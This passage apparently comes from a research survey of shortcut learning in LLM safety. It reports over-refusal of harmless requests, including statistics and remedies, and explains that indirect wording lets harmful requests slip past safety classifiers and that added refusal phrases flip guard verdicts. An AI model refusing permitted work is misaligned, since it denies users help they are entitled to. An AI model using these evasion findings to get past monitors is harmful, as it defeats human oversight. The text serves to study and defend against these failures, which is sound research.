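The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p(v) is the token's probability. H is zero when the model is certain. On harmful requests, Llama's average entropy was 0.04 after training with the statement first and 1.11 after training on reasons alone. On XSTest's harmless questions, the averages were 0.25 and 0.84, respectively. The low values show that the model had become confident about how to open, as one would expect when nearly all its training refusals begin alike, but they don't show which words made it confident.

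To find those words, the researchers blanked out one token of the prompt at a time, measured how much the entropy changed, and sorted the most influential words by hand. In 79 XSTest questions, these words were risky-looking in 61 per cent of cases for the model trained with the statement. For the model trained on reasons alone, they were never risky-looking, and 99 per cent were meaningful parts of the question. This comparison depends on someone's judgement of what counts as meaningful, and a word that changes the entropy of the first token may not decide whether the model refuses.

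The substitution tests are stronger because they change the training data and measure how the model's behavior changes. One test replaced the standard refusals with 15 differently worded ones. Another put the neutral phrase "Thank you for asking!" before the reasons. The table gives the percentage of XSTest questions answered.

| Opening of the safety responses | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
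|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard statement | 39 | 49 | 44 | 37 |
| 15 varied statements | 55 | 63 | 44 | 43 |
| "Thank you for asking!" | 44 | 55 | 51 | 54 |
| Reasons alone | 71 | 75 | 68 | 65 |

The neutral phrase caused much of the over-refusal even though it doesn't refuse anything. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, one model thanked the user for asking and then recommended a plumber. A fixed opening can therefore trigger cautious text regardless of its meaning. Varying the refusals helped three of the models but not Gemma. It also raised the share of AdvBench's harmful requests that Mistral answered from 1 to 10 per cent.

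The most direct test used five words: drug, kill, money, steal and shoot. For each word, Kim and Kim trained a variant of each of the four models on refusals that contained the statement only if the request contained that word, as about 51 of the 256 requests did. They then asked the variants 50 harmless questions about each word. Compared with training on reasons alone, attaching the statement to a word lowered the share of questions answered by an average of 17 points for that word and 6 points for the other four. In 18 of 20 cases, the variant with the statement attached to a word answered fewer questions about that word than any of the other four variants did, and in the remaining two it tied for fewest.

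This is good evidence that the statement can become tied to particular words, but those words don't account for all of its effect. Llama answered 60 per cent of the harmless money questions after training on reasons alone, 42 per cent when the statement was attached to any of the other words, and 36 per cent when it was attached to "money". Most of the decline came from having the statement in the data at all.

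Word association cannot fully explain the false refusals. A refusal statement causes fewer of them at the end of a response than at the beginning, even though it occurs with the same risky words. Position probably matters because the first words of a response strongly influence the rest, as research on shallow safety alignment has found. The models trained on reasons alone still failed to answer 25 to 35 per cent of the XSTest questions, so risky wording misleads them even without a fixed refusal sentence. The experiments show that the refusal statement causes false refusals under this kind of training, and that word association is probably part of the reason.

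### Strict judging, light training and clear refusals

The size of the effect depends partly on what the judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, counts as a refusal. It includes any response with an apology, disclaimer or ethical caution, even if a full answer follows. One model apologised for having no physical abilities and then gave tips on shooting a goal in football, and the judge counted this as a refusal. Models trained with the statement are the most likely to write such mixed responses, so they may have been more helpful than the 39 per cent suggests. Kim and Kim found close agreement between the judge and human raters, but they compared them only on responses from a model trained on reasons alone. Strict judging can't explain the whole gap, though, because "Thank you for asking!" is not a disclaimer.

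The training was also much lighter than a commercial developer's. Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 85 per cent of the XSTest questions, more than any of the fine-tuned variants in the first table, and 4 per cent of the MaliciousInstruct requests. Meta has not disclosed the training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether it avoided the problem through different refusals, more harmless examples or later reinforcement learning.

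Dropping the statement has another drawback, which these benchmarks do not measure. If a reply only explains why counterfeiting is illegal, the user is never told that the model will not help. With a borderline request, a user could mistake a vague warning for the best answer available. Users do care about being told when a model is withholding help. In June 2026 Anthropic planned to quietly lower the quality of some answers to prompts that seemed intended to help build competing language models, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes an immediate outcry. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls filters frustrating but legitimate when users are told they have triggered them, and objects far more to undisclosed filters. A reply that gives only reasons is more open than an undisclosed filter, since the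 user can at least see that there is an objection.

Putting the statement last keeps the refusal explicit and recovers 42 to 86 per cent of the XSTest gain from removing the statement, depending on the model.

### Other remedies

Another approach leaves the refusals unchanged and adds harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Xue, Qi and colleagues (*Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, 2026) argue that models also learn to refuse in response to the harmless parts of a harmful request, such as "Can you help me" or "create a video". They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request, so that a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 4 per cent of these harmless versions before safety training and 71 per cent after it, even though the training included ordinary instructions. It refused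 fewer of them as they were paraphrased further from the original wording.

Xue and colleagues then trained the model to answer 248 such harmless versions, in place of about 22,000 ordinary instructions. Refusals of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench fell from 96 to 56 per cent, and refusals of school math problems fell from 96 to 1 per cent. The success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark rose from 1.4 to 8.0 per cent. The model still refused far more of the harmless JailbreakBench requests than it had before safety training, when it refused 10 per cent. When trained with the ordinary instructions, it had refused nearly every math problem, so it had apparently learned to refuse by default and not just in response to risky vocabulary.

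Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, ask why false refusals persist even when the training data contains correct answers to risky-looking questions. Let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of the helpful answer, for one harmless question. A small training step of size η on harmful examples changes m by approximately

η · ⟨ g_refuse − g_help , g_harm ⟩

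Here g_harm is the combined gradient from the harmful examples, g_refuse and g_help are the gradients that would teach the model to refuse or answer the harmless question, and the angle brackets denote the dot product. If g_harm resembles g_refuse more than g_help, learning to refuse harmful requests also makes the model more likely to refuse the harmless one. The researchers measured this pattern in Llama 2 7B Chat. They also found that gradients from different harmful examples are very similar, so their effects add up. Identical refusal statements may be one cause of that similarity.

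GOAL takes the gradients of harmless examples that look risky and removes the few directions in which the gradients of harmful examples are concentrated. The harmful examples still train the model to refuse. GOAL does not weaken their gradients, because that could weaken the refusals that developers want. It also trains the model to represent the two kinds of request differently. In relative terms, GOAL reduced false refusals by up to 14 per cent more than the next best method, without making the model less safe.

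Some methods are applied after training. SCANS adjusts the model's internal activity along directions associated with refusal, and Self-CD compares the model's predictions with and without an emphasis on safety and discounts the difference. Kim and Kim tested each on the Llama model trained with the statement first. The share of XSTest questions answered rose from 39 per cent to 52 per cent with SCANS and 50 per cent with Self-CD, but changing the training data raised it to 71 per cent. When combined with reasons that named the requested act, SCANS reached 84 per cent and Self-CD 86 per cent.

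### Current false-refusal rates

Developers now report very low refusal rates for some kinds of harmless request. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) states that Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, refused one of 300 legitimate requests about elections (0.33 per cent). Claude Opus 5.5 refused none of the harmless questions in a test about eating disorders. Each of these tests covers a topic rather than collecting harmless requests that sound harmful, so the figures are not comparable with XSTest scores.

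Results for security work have been less consistent. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. Haiku 5.5 improved on Haiku 4.5 in both respects. It refused 84 per cent of harmful coding requests, up from 67, and helped with 99 per cent of permitted security requests, up from 89.

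Separate safety classifiers now cause many of the blocks that users of the strongest models encounter. When Claude Fable 5 appeared in June 2026, the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic had deliberately started with a very broad biology classifier and later rewrote its rules to include detailed exemptions for harmless uses. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that the model itself rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, while Fable 5.1's classifiers still blocked some harmless uses as a safety margin.

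## Harm-detection datasets whose wording gives away the label

A safety classifier learns to recognise harm from texts labelled harmful or harmless. If the two groups differ in vocabulary, it can learn the vocabulary instead, much as a chat model can learn to refuse any request that contains "kill". Many safety classifiers are language models. An alternative is an activation probe, a small classifier that takes the internal activations of the model it monitors as input and needs almost no extra compute. Both language-model classifiers and probes need the same kind of labelled data.

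### Why harmful examples share a vocabulary

Developers often take harmful and harmless texts from different sources. The training set for *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a fast prompt filter, combined 13,000 prompts from an Anthropic collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers with 13,000 prompts from a general instruction set. Any difference in phrasing between the two sources then helps predict the label. The test set took its harmful prompts from new sources but its harmless ones from the same instruction set, so it could not reveal whether a classifier had only learned to recognise that set.

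People who write harmful prompts for a dataset tend to state the harm outright. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) counted the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests. Phrases that name a crime, ask for a step-by-step guide or mention avoiding detection were common. Many requests were near-copies of one another. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11 per cent of AdvBench's 520 requests were unique, compared with nearly 94 per cent of an equally large sample of school math problems.

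Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained each probe on one set of harmful requests and one set of ordinary prompts. The probes classified new examples from the same two sets with more than 98 per cent accuracy. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the frequencies of words and short phrases, usually exceeded 95 per cent. But probes trained on one harmful set recognised at most 43 per cent of the requests in AdvBench and 31 per cent in HarmBench, and some recognised almost none.

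To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar and length. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. The probes correctly labelled only 8 to 37 per cent of these versions as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, accuracy rose to 83 to 100 per cent. The probes had therefore learned the typical form of a harmful request. They also relied on vocabulary, since they flagged as harmful 40 to 80 per cent of the harmless questions in XSTest, which contain words such as "kill".

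### Word counts on public datasets

Wu and Wei checked 26 public safety datasets for wording that gives away the label. The datasets cover harmful requests, toxic comments, jailbreaks and other risks. Wu and Wei needed data that was not too easy because they wanted to predict how well a probe would work from the size of the monitored model and the number of labelled examples. They had already excluded one other dataset, which used a single template and leaked many of its test labels.

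Wu and Wei's word-count test used a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words and two-word phrases in a text but not how they fit together. The test resembles the partial-input baseline from inference research, except that it hides the order of the words instead of half the text. Where a dataset recorded which examples came from the same conversation or template, they kept those examples on the same side of the train-test split. They could score 14 of the datasets this way, with AUROCs from 0.70 to 1.00.

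They then trained a probe on the activity of Qwen2.5-7B. With only 32 labelled examples, it reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 on seven of the 14 datasets. With the largest training sets (up to about 32,000 examples), it reached between 0.90 and 1.00 on all 14.

Wu and Wei conclude that words alone separate the labels in all of these datasets. That is fair for a dataset with an AUROC near 1.00, but at 0.70 the classifier still wrongly ranks three in ten pairs of harmful and harmless examples. The probe's ability to learn from only 32 examples is weaker evidence of an artifact than the word counts are, because a language model may already represent harm clearly enough for a probe to find it with so few.

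A more direct test is to remove the telltale words from the texts. In *The Illusion of Intent*, this lowered the AUROC of probes on several language models from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe with no useful signal would score about 0.5. These probes instead ranked the harmful prompt as safer in more than 90% of harmful-harmless pairs, so some other difference between the edited texts must have reversed their rankings.

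### Minimal pairs and the word ledger

To keep wording from giving away the label, Wu and Wei built six datasets from minimal pairs. In their general-harm dataset, each pair consists of a harmful request and a harmless version that keeps as many of its words as possible. Claude wrote about 523,000 of these pairs from requests in 31 public sources.

One source request is "How can I make some counterfeit money?", where the word "counterfeit" reveals the harmful label. Claude first rewrote the request as a real person might type it: "tell me which printer turns out passable twenty pound notes at home". It then made the harmless twin by replacing "twenty pound" with "stage money". Both versions mention a printer, notes and passing inspection, so a classifier can only tell them apart by what the person wants to print. This pair differs by two words, but the median twin changes seven, and only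 15 per cent of pairs differ by three or fewer.

Careful pairs can still add up to a biased dataset if the same word keeps deciding the label. Wu and Wei therefore ran a ledger while Claude was writing. For each word w, apart from a few common function words, it calculated

debt(w) = pairs with w only on the harmful side − pairs with w only on the harmless side

Once a word had appeared in 30 more pairs on one side, harmful or harmless, than on the other, the ledger listed it for the side where it was less common, and Claude was to use it there in later pairs. A program updated the ledger every minute. Claude could also use the word on both sides. For example, one harmful request asks how to hold a worker to a debt "she can never pay off", and its harmless twin asks how to help her out of that debt.

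The ledger did not keep every word balanced. When the writing was finished, "never" had an imbalance of 13,896 pairs towards the harmful side, and "own" had an imbalance of 14,815 towards the harmless side. Wu and Wei then edited about half of the one-sided pairs for the six most unbalanced groups of words, which reduced the imbalance to 7,377 pairs for "never" and 5,988 for "own".

These remaining cues are individually weak. A classifier that compared both halves of a pair, chose the one with "never" as harmful and guessed when the word didn't distinguish them would be right about 50.7 per cent of the time. For "own", the figure is 50.6 per cent. However, a classifier can combine many such words, and the researchers edited only six groups. Some of the imbalance also reflects meaning, since taking money from your own account is harmless, unlike taking it from someone else's.

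Two of the quality filters could have added cues. One rejected harmful requests that contained overt words such as "illegal" or "steal", and the other rejected harmless requests that contained phrases about avoiding detection. Each filter applied to only one request in each pair, so the words it excluded could still appear in the other request.

Removing overt wording also makes some labels debatable. When a model checked each request separately, its verdict differed from the label for at least one request in 5.26 per cent of the pairs, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear. Wu and Wei kept these pairs and recorded the mismatches.

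They used the pairs to study probes, but developers can also train a deployed classifier on such data. *HaloGuard 1.0* paired harmful prompts with about 156,000 harmless twins that keep the topic and the risky vocabulary but change the purpose. The twins take the viewpoint of a defender or a scholar and refer to real laws, cases or datasets. If the harmful prompts rarely do so, a classifier could learn a new shortcut and treat a scholarly tone as a sign that a prompt is harmless.

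### Harmful words as legitimate evidence

Harmful requests use harmful words, so a high score from a word-count classifier doesn't necessarily mean that a dataset is flawed. A request for help with a bomb usually contains "bomb", and a classifier that ignored the word would perform worse. Researchers had the same argument about film reviews, where "amazing" predicts a positive label because it expresses praise. As with partial-input baselines, a high score also doesn't show that any other classifier relies on the words.

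Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, illustrate how hard it is to measure a model's reliance on wording that gives away the label. They studied guards that approve or block an AI agent's next action. In one dataset, a tag marks text an attacker has planted in the material the agent reads. All 352 unsafe steps contained this tag, but so did 321 of the 868 safe ones. The tag is a legitimate reason for caution because it shows the text came from outside.

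Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the guard, blocked 74 per cent of the safe steps with the tag and 0.4 per cent of those without it. The two groups of steps also differed in many other ways, so the tag may not explain the whole gap. When the researchers changed only the tag's wording in 32 safe steps, Haiku blocked them 17 percentage points less often. GPT-5.6 Luna had a gap of 10 points between steps with and without the tag, but changing the wording had no effect on it on average. The new tag still identified the text as untrusted, so this experiment measures sensitivity to the tag's exact wording, not to its warning.

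Safety classifiers can also learn from lopsided data without reacting to every risky word. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) trained a small classifier on WildGuardMix, a popular safety dataset, and it did better on XSTest than the much larger Llama Guard 3. But *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (2025) reports that current safety classifiers often rely on keywords that happen to match the training labels, and that their performance drops significantly when the keywords change.

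### Blunt and indirect wording

A classifier that handles harmless uses of "kill" correctly may still miss harm described in mild terms. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested this with 647 harmful requests, each written in indirect, direct and blunt versions. Language models and two human annotators checked that the three versions were requests for the same thing. Each classifier used a threshold at which it flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat prompts. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15 per cent of the indirect requests and 94 per cent of the blunt ones. The corresponding figures were 40 and 99 per cent for Qwen3Guard, 54 and 99 for WildGuard, and 59 and 76 for gpt-oss-safeguard.

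This partly answers the objection about legitimate evidence. Overt words are good evidence of harm, but these classifiers also treat the absence of such words as good evidence that a request is harmless, when it is poor evidence. Attackers can exploit this by wording harmful requests to sound harmless.

Karne then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on different versions of the same requests. The table's first column gives the percentage of indirect harmful requests the classifier caught, counting only held-out requests that a chat model had not refused. The other two columns give the percentage of harmless requests it wrongly flagged.

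| Fine-tuning data | Indirect harmful requests caught | Indirect harmless requests flagged | XSTest harmless questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Original harmful requests, ordinary harmless prompts | 42.2 | 0.2 | 13.7 |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 97.8 | 16.1 | 11.2 |
| Both kinds in three wordings | 88.9 | 1.1 | 9.4 |
| The same, with harmless requests that use risky words | 87.6 | 1.1 | 4.8 |

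In each dataset, the classifier learned to treat any style that occurred under only one label as a sign of that label. When only harmful requests had indirect versions, it learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Rewriting the harmless prompts in the same way almost eliminated that error. The ordinary harmless prompts contained few risky words, so fine-tuning also made the classifier more likely to flag harmless requests that contained them. Adding harmless requests with risky words, along with a penalty for changing the scores of harmless text, halved these false alarms but left them above the original level.

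OR-Bench, a common source of harmless examples, contains prompts that resemble harmful ones, and many of its prompts are indirect. When Karne added 1,350 of them to the original harmful requests, the classifier did worse, catching only 3.5 per cent of the indirect harmful requests, because it had learned to treat indirect wording as safe.

### Refusals that are always labelled harmless

Training data for classifiers that check a model's responses has a different artifact. Developers often collect harmless responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful responses from models without it. In the resulting data, refusals are almost perfectly correlated with the harmless label.

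In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted how often this happens in two training datasets that label both refusal and harmfulness. The table covers responses to harmful prompts.

| Response | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refuses, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Complies, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
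| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

A classifier could label 89 per cent of the responses in WildGuardMix and 93 per cent of those in GR-Train correctly just by deciding whether the response refuses. The labels may all be right, since a plain refusal is harmless, but the data lacks responses that contain both a refusal and harmful content. Models do produce such responses. In the tests of shallow alignment, for example, they sometimes began to refuse and then gave a harmful answer.

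To test whether classifiers had learned this shortcut, Feng and colleagues added short refusal phrases to responses labelled harmful. They counted a failure if at least one of three phrases changed the verdict from harmful to harmless. As a control, they did the same with three sentences that were not refusals. The table shows failures as a percentage of 282 harmful responses.

| Classifier | Training data | Refusal added | Control |
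|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 18.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

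These figures understate the effect on WildGuard, because they include harmful responses that it missed even before the edits. It had caught 67 per cent of the unedited responses, so the added refusals reversed more than half of its correct classifications. In the controls, an extra sentence alone had little effect.

The two classifiers trained on Aegis2 data failed only slightly more often with a refusal than with a control sentence. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added synthetic safe responses, among them refusals, explanations of the possible harm, offers of other help and changes of subject. The training data therefore contains harmless responses that aren't refusals. The result is consistent with the explanation that the data causes the shortcut, but it isn't a controlled test, because the classifiers also differ in their underlying models and training methods. Feng and colleagues did not retrain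 one model on each kind of data.

Mistaking the whole response for a refusal does not account for all of the classifiers' failures. Five of the classifiers give a separate verdict on whether a response is a refusal. When an added phrase changed the harm verdict, it also changed the refusal verdict from no to yes in only 19 to 66 per cent of cases, depending on the classifier.

### Masking the parts that carry the shortcut

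That partial separation suggested that a repair could remove the shortcut and leave the recognition of real refusals intact. Feng and colleagues looked for the parts of each classifier that carried the shortcut and switched them off, without retraining the rest. They gave every attention head and every neuron in the feed-forward layers a switch, and chose the settings that minimised

loss = 10 · (error of the kept parts on correct verdicts) + (error of the removed parts on mistaken verdicts) + 10 · (share of parts removed)

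The first term preserves normal behaviour, the second puts the parts that produce the mistake into the removed group, and the third keeps that group small. For most classifiers, the examples were 300 cases in which an added refusal had changed the verdict and 150 ordinary responses, half of which were refusals. The final masks removed between 0.7 and 8.6 per cent of the parts, and removing them adds no computation when the classifier runs.

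The researchers used masks to repair seven classifiers and left out the two trained on Aegis2 data, which had little to repair. The mean failure rate fell from 16.39 to 3.44 per cent. WildGuard's fell from 37.7 to 2.9 per cent, but GuardReasoner 1B still failed in 11.7 per cent of cases. On two other test sets, the masks reduced the mean failure rate from 20.4 to 4.1 per cent and from 17.0 to 4.0 per cent. They reduced failures even when the refusal appeared in a different part of the response than in the data used to fit them. The five classifiers that report refusals still recognised 96.9 per cent of real refusals on average, down from 98.9 per cent.

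Feng and colleagues report that the repair broadly preserved normal performance, because the mean F1 score, which combines recall and precision, hardly changed (75.3 before and 75.0 after). But mean recall, the share of harmful responses caught, rose from 71.6 to 76.7 per cent, so precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful, must have fallen. For Llama Guard 3 1B, the published scores imply a drop in precision from about 70 to 56 per cent. Some of the repaired classifiers therefore became stricter overall, which would also reduce the measured failures. This explains little of WildGuard's improvement, since its recall rose by less than 5 points while its failure rate fell by 35.

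Masking suits someone who has a trained classifier but cannot rebuild its training data. WildGuardMix lacks harmful responses that contain a refusal. A developer who controls the data could add them instead of masking, but Feng and colleagues did not test this.

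## Methods for finding shortcuts in a dataset or a trained model

Feng and colleagues could test for the refusal shortcut because they already suspected it and knew which phrases to add. Auditors of a new dataset often have no specific shortcut in mind, and each method they can use supports a different claim.

| Claim | Methods | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The data contains a regularity | Word counts, partial-input baselines, linear separability, regression on features | Whether a trained model uses it |
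| A trained model relies on it | Edits that change one feature; weaker evidence from counterfactual memorization | Whether a policy trained on that model changes |
| The reliance changes the policy | Training a second policy on altered data | Whether the change is harmful |

Evidence for one claim does not carry over to the next, so an audit needs a separate test for each.

### Regression on listed features

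An auditor with a list of candidate features can measure each one in both responses and check whether the difference predicts the label. Write f for the difference in a feature between responses A and B, and ℓ for the difference in word count. A logistic regression then fits

P(A chosen) = σ( α + β·f + γ·ℓ )

The constant α accounts for any preference for the response shown first. The weight β measures how the feature relates to the label when both responses have the same length. Raising f by one unit multiplies A's odds of winning by exp(β).

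In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used this method to compare five preference datasets. For 10,000 pairs from each, GPT-5 mini marked which response had more of a feature, such as an informal tone. Several features had opposite effects in different datasets. For example, flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. A regression on a mixture of such datasets could find no effect, so auditors should run the regression on each source separately.

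The regression controls only for the features it includes, so leaving out length can inflate the weight for lists, as it did for LMSYS. But controlling for length can hide some of what readers value. Movva and colleagues add that they cannot tell whether a feature causes people's choices, but that a model can learn it either way.

### Features that nobody listed

To find features without a list, Movva and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features at a time. Their procedure has five steps:

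1. An embedding model turns each response into a vector of numbers, and the auditor subtracts one response's vector from the other's.
2. The autoencoder learns 32 features, of which about four are active for any one pair.
3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes the difference in words.
4. A second model applies this description to 300 other pairs. The auditor keeps the feature only if the model's answers correlate with its activity.
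5. A regression that controls for length estimates how each remaining feature relates to the label.

The first four steps do not use the labels, so developers can check which differences a dataset contains before paying anyone to label it.

Across seven datasets, an average of 20 of the 32 descriptions passed the fourth step. The features predicted people's choices with an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a fine-tuned reward model, so they miss part of what a reward model can learn. In Community, where some annotators had explained their choices, 60 per cent of the explanations matched an active feature, against 33 per cent for randomly chosen inactive features.

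The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the average change in predicted win rate, in percentage points, at equal length.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Community | Gives practical steps instead of advice on mindset | +17 |
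| Helpful-and-harmless | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

When the researchers read the pairs behind the sustainability result, they found that the topic was mostly irrelevant to the prompts. Political preference seems a less likely explanation, because 75 per cent of Community's annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability in general, even when a user asks about it.

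In Chatbot Arena data, many of the refusals that lost were correct responses to harmful requests, and the responses that beat them were often unsafe. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, where random guessing would score 25, and its other scores did not clearly change. This shows that the original labels had taught the reward model to prefer unsafe answers.

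The method misses some patterns. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, because text embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. Thirty-two features are also too few to cover everything; with 128, the number of distinct, well-described features in Community rose from 24 to 72.

Language models can also propose features directly. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) uses one to compress a preference dataset into a short list of written principles. Movva and colleagues found that the autoencoder identified more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as the prompting method, including a preference for unsafe answers on Chatbot Arena that the prompting method missed.

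### Editing one feature at a time

To show that a reward model relies on a feature, an auditor can change the feature and see whether the score moves:

1. Collect responses to the kind of prompt that matters, some with the feature and some without.
2. Have a language model add or remove the feature and leave everything else alone.
3. Check that the feature has changed.
4. Score both versions with the reward model and average the differences.
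5. Ask people which version they prefer, since the reward model may be right to respond to the feature.

The main flaw is in the second step, where a rewrite meant to change one feature often changes others. For example, GPT-4o corrects spelling mistakes even when told to change only that feature.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem with a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with one. One such review, which began "It wsa great", had a reward of −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great", it also fixed the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. An auditor who compared the two versions would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points.

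The correction is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o put the vowel back, so the review began "It was great", without the typos. The reward stayed at −5.6. Both rewritten versions have correct spelling, so the difference between their rewards gives the right answer, zero.

A short calculation shows when a single rewrite misleads. Let τ be the feature's true effect on the reward and p the share of responses that have the feature. Let e₁ be the amount by which tidying raises the reward of responses that start with the feature, and e₀ the same for the others. Comparing each original with one rewrite gives, on average,

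τ + (1 − p)·e₀ − p·e₁

The errors cancel only by chance, for instance when half the responses have the feature and tidying helps both groups equally. Comparing the first rewrite with the second gives τ if the second rewrite does no further tidying.

As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of average rewards both fell further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice costs about $60.

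Their proof that the method works assumes that a rewrite has the same side effects whether it adds or removes the feature. Spelling corrections fit this assumption, but many other side effects do not. For example, adding detail lengthens a response and removing detail shortens it, so the second rewrite reverses both changes and the comparison still mixes detail with length. Bharadwaj and colleagues' twice-rewritten pairs had this problem. The proof also assumes that a side effect changes the reward by the same amount whether or not the response has the feature.

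On several leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much larger with plain averages than with double rewriting. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artifact of comparing plain averages. This is too strong as a general claim, because Kim and colleagues reversed many rankings by changing length. But the result is a good reason not to treat correlations between length and reward in earlier studies as measures of how much a model relies on length.

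### Searching for biases in a reward model

Edits test one candidate at a time, so several groups have automated the search for candidates. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model compare responses with their rewards and propose features that might explain the scores. They tested each proposal by editing responses, kept the best ones and asked for variations. A feature counted as a bias if adding it raised the average reward but made a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefer the version without it.

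The final tests used three rewriting models from different companies to reduce the influence of side effects. Each p-value was also multiplied by the number of candidates (the standard Bonferroni correction), because a search through many features will find some that seem to work by chance.

The reward model tested was Skywork-V2-8B, which ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2 at the time. Of the 17 candidates that reached the last test, 10 were significant for both the reward model and the judge. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search that found it started from a sampled response with a typo, then tried repeated words, which lowered the reward, and then extra spaces, which raised it. In answers about invented events, adding made-up details raised the reward by 2.5 points, but the judge chose the version with those details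 only 16 per cent of the time.

The measured effect of a feature depends on the prompts used. Lists barely changed the reward on a broad mixture of prompts (+0.02) but raised it much more on requests for how-to guides (+2.30). The choice of judge also affects which preferences count as biases. One confirmed bias was a preference for responses that suggest a mental health professional to users distressed by a conspiracy theory, which many people would consider good advice.

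*BiasScope* (2026) applies a similar search to language models used as judges. It edits responses to trigger known biases, has the judge explain its mistakes, and gives the explanations to a second model that looks for new biases. It then uses a separate test dataset to check which of these new biases are real.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that takes a prompt and two responses and describes behaviours that might have earned one response the higher reward. The researchers then test each explanation by editing the responses. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring one should lower that response's reward. Explanations that pass both tests become the chosen examples for DPO, and those that fail become the rejected ones.

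Requiring both tests gives some protection against side effects. If rewriting always shifts the reward by e, adding the behaviour changes it by τ + e and removing it changes it by −τ + e. Both changes have the expected sign only if τ is larger than the size of e. A side effect that reverses with the direction of the edit, such as a change in length, can still pass both tests.

For the reward model FsfairX, 48 per cent of the explanations from a 4-billion-parameter explainer passed both tests, up from 32 per cent before DPO. The pass rate was 36 per cent for GPT-4o and 21 per cent for an older method with a fixed list of attributes. More than half of even the best explainer's explanations were wrong or at least unconfirmed, so they are better used as hypotheses to check than as findings.

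From 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six possible biases:

- padding that repeats the answer
- formal, polished wording
- restating the user's details
- mentioning related topics that the user did not ask about
- more assertive phrasing, such as "should expect" for "can expect"
- precise confidence figures that make an answer look better calibrated

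They then retrained the reward model on pairs in which the rejected response had one of these features. Its score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7, but an equal amount of ordinary preference data had raised it to 76.2. On a second test, the targeted data accounted for most of the gain.

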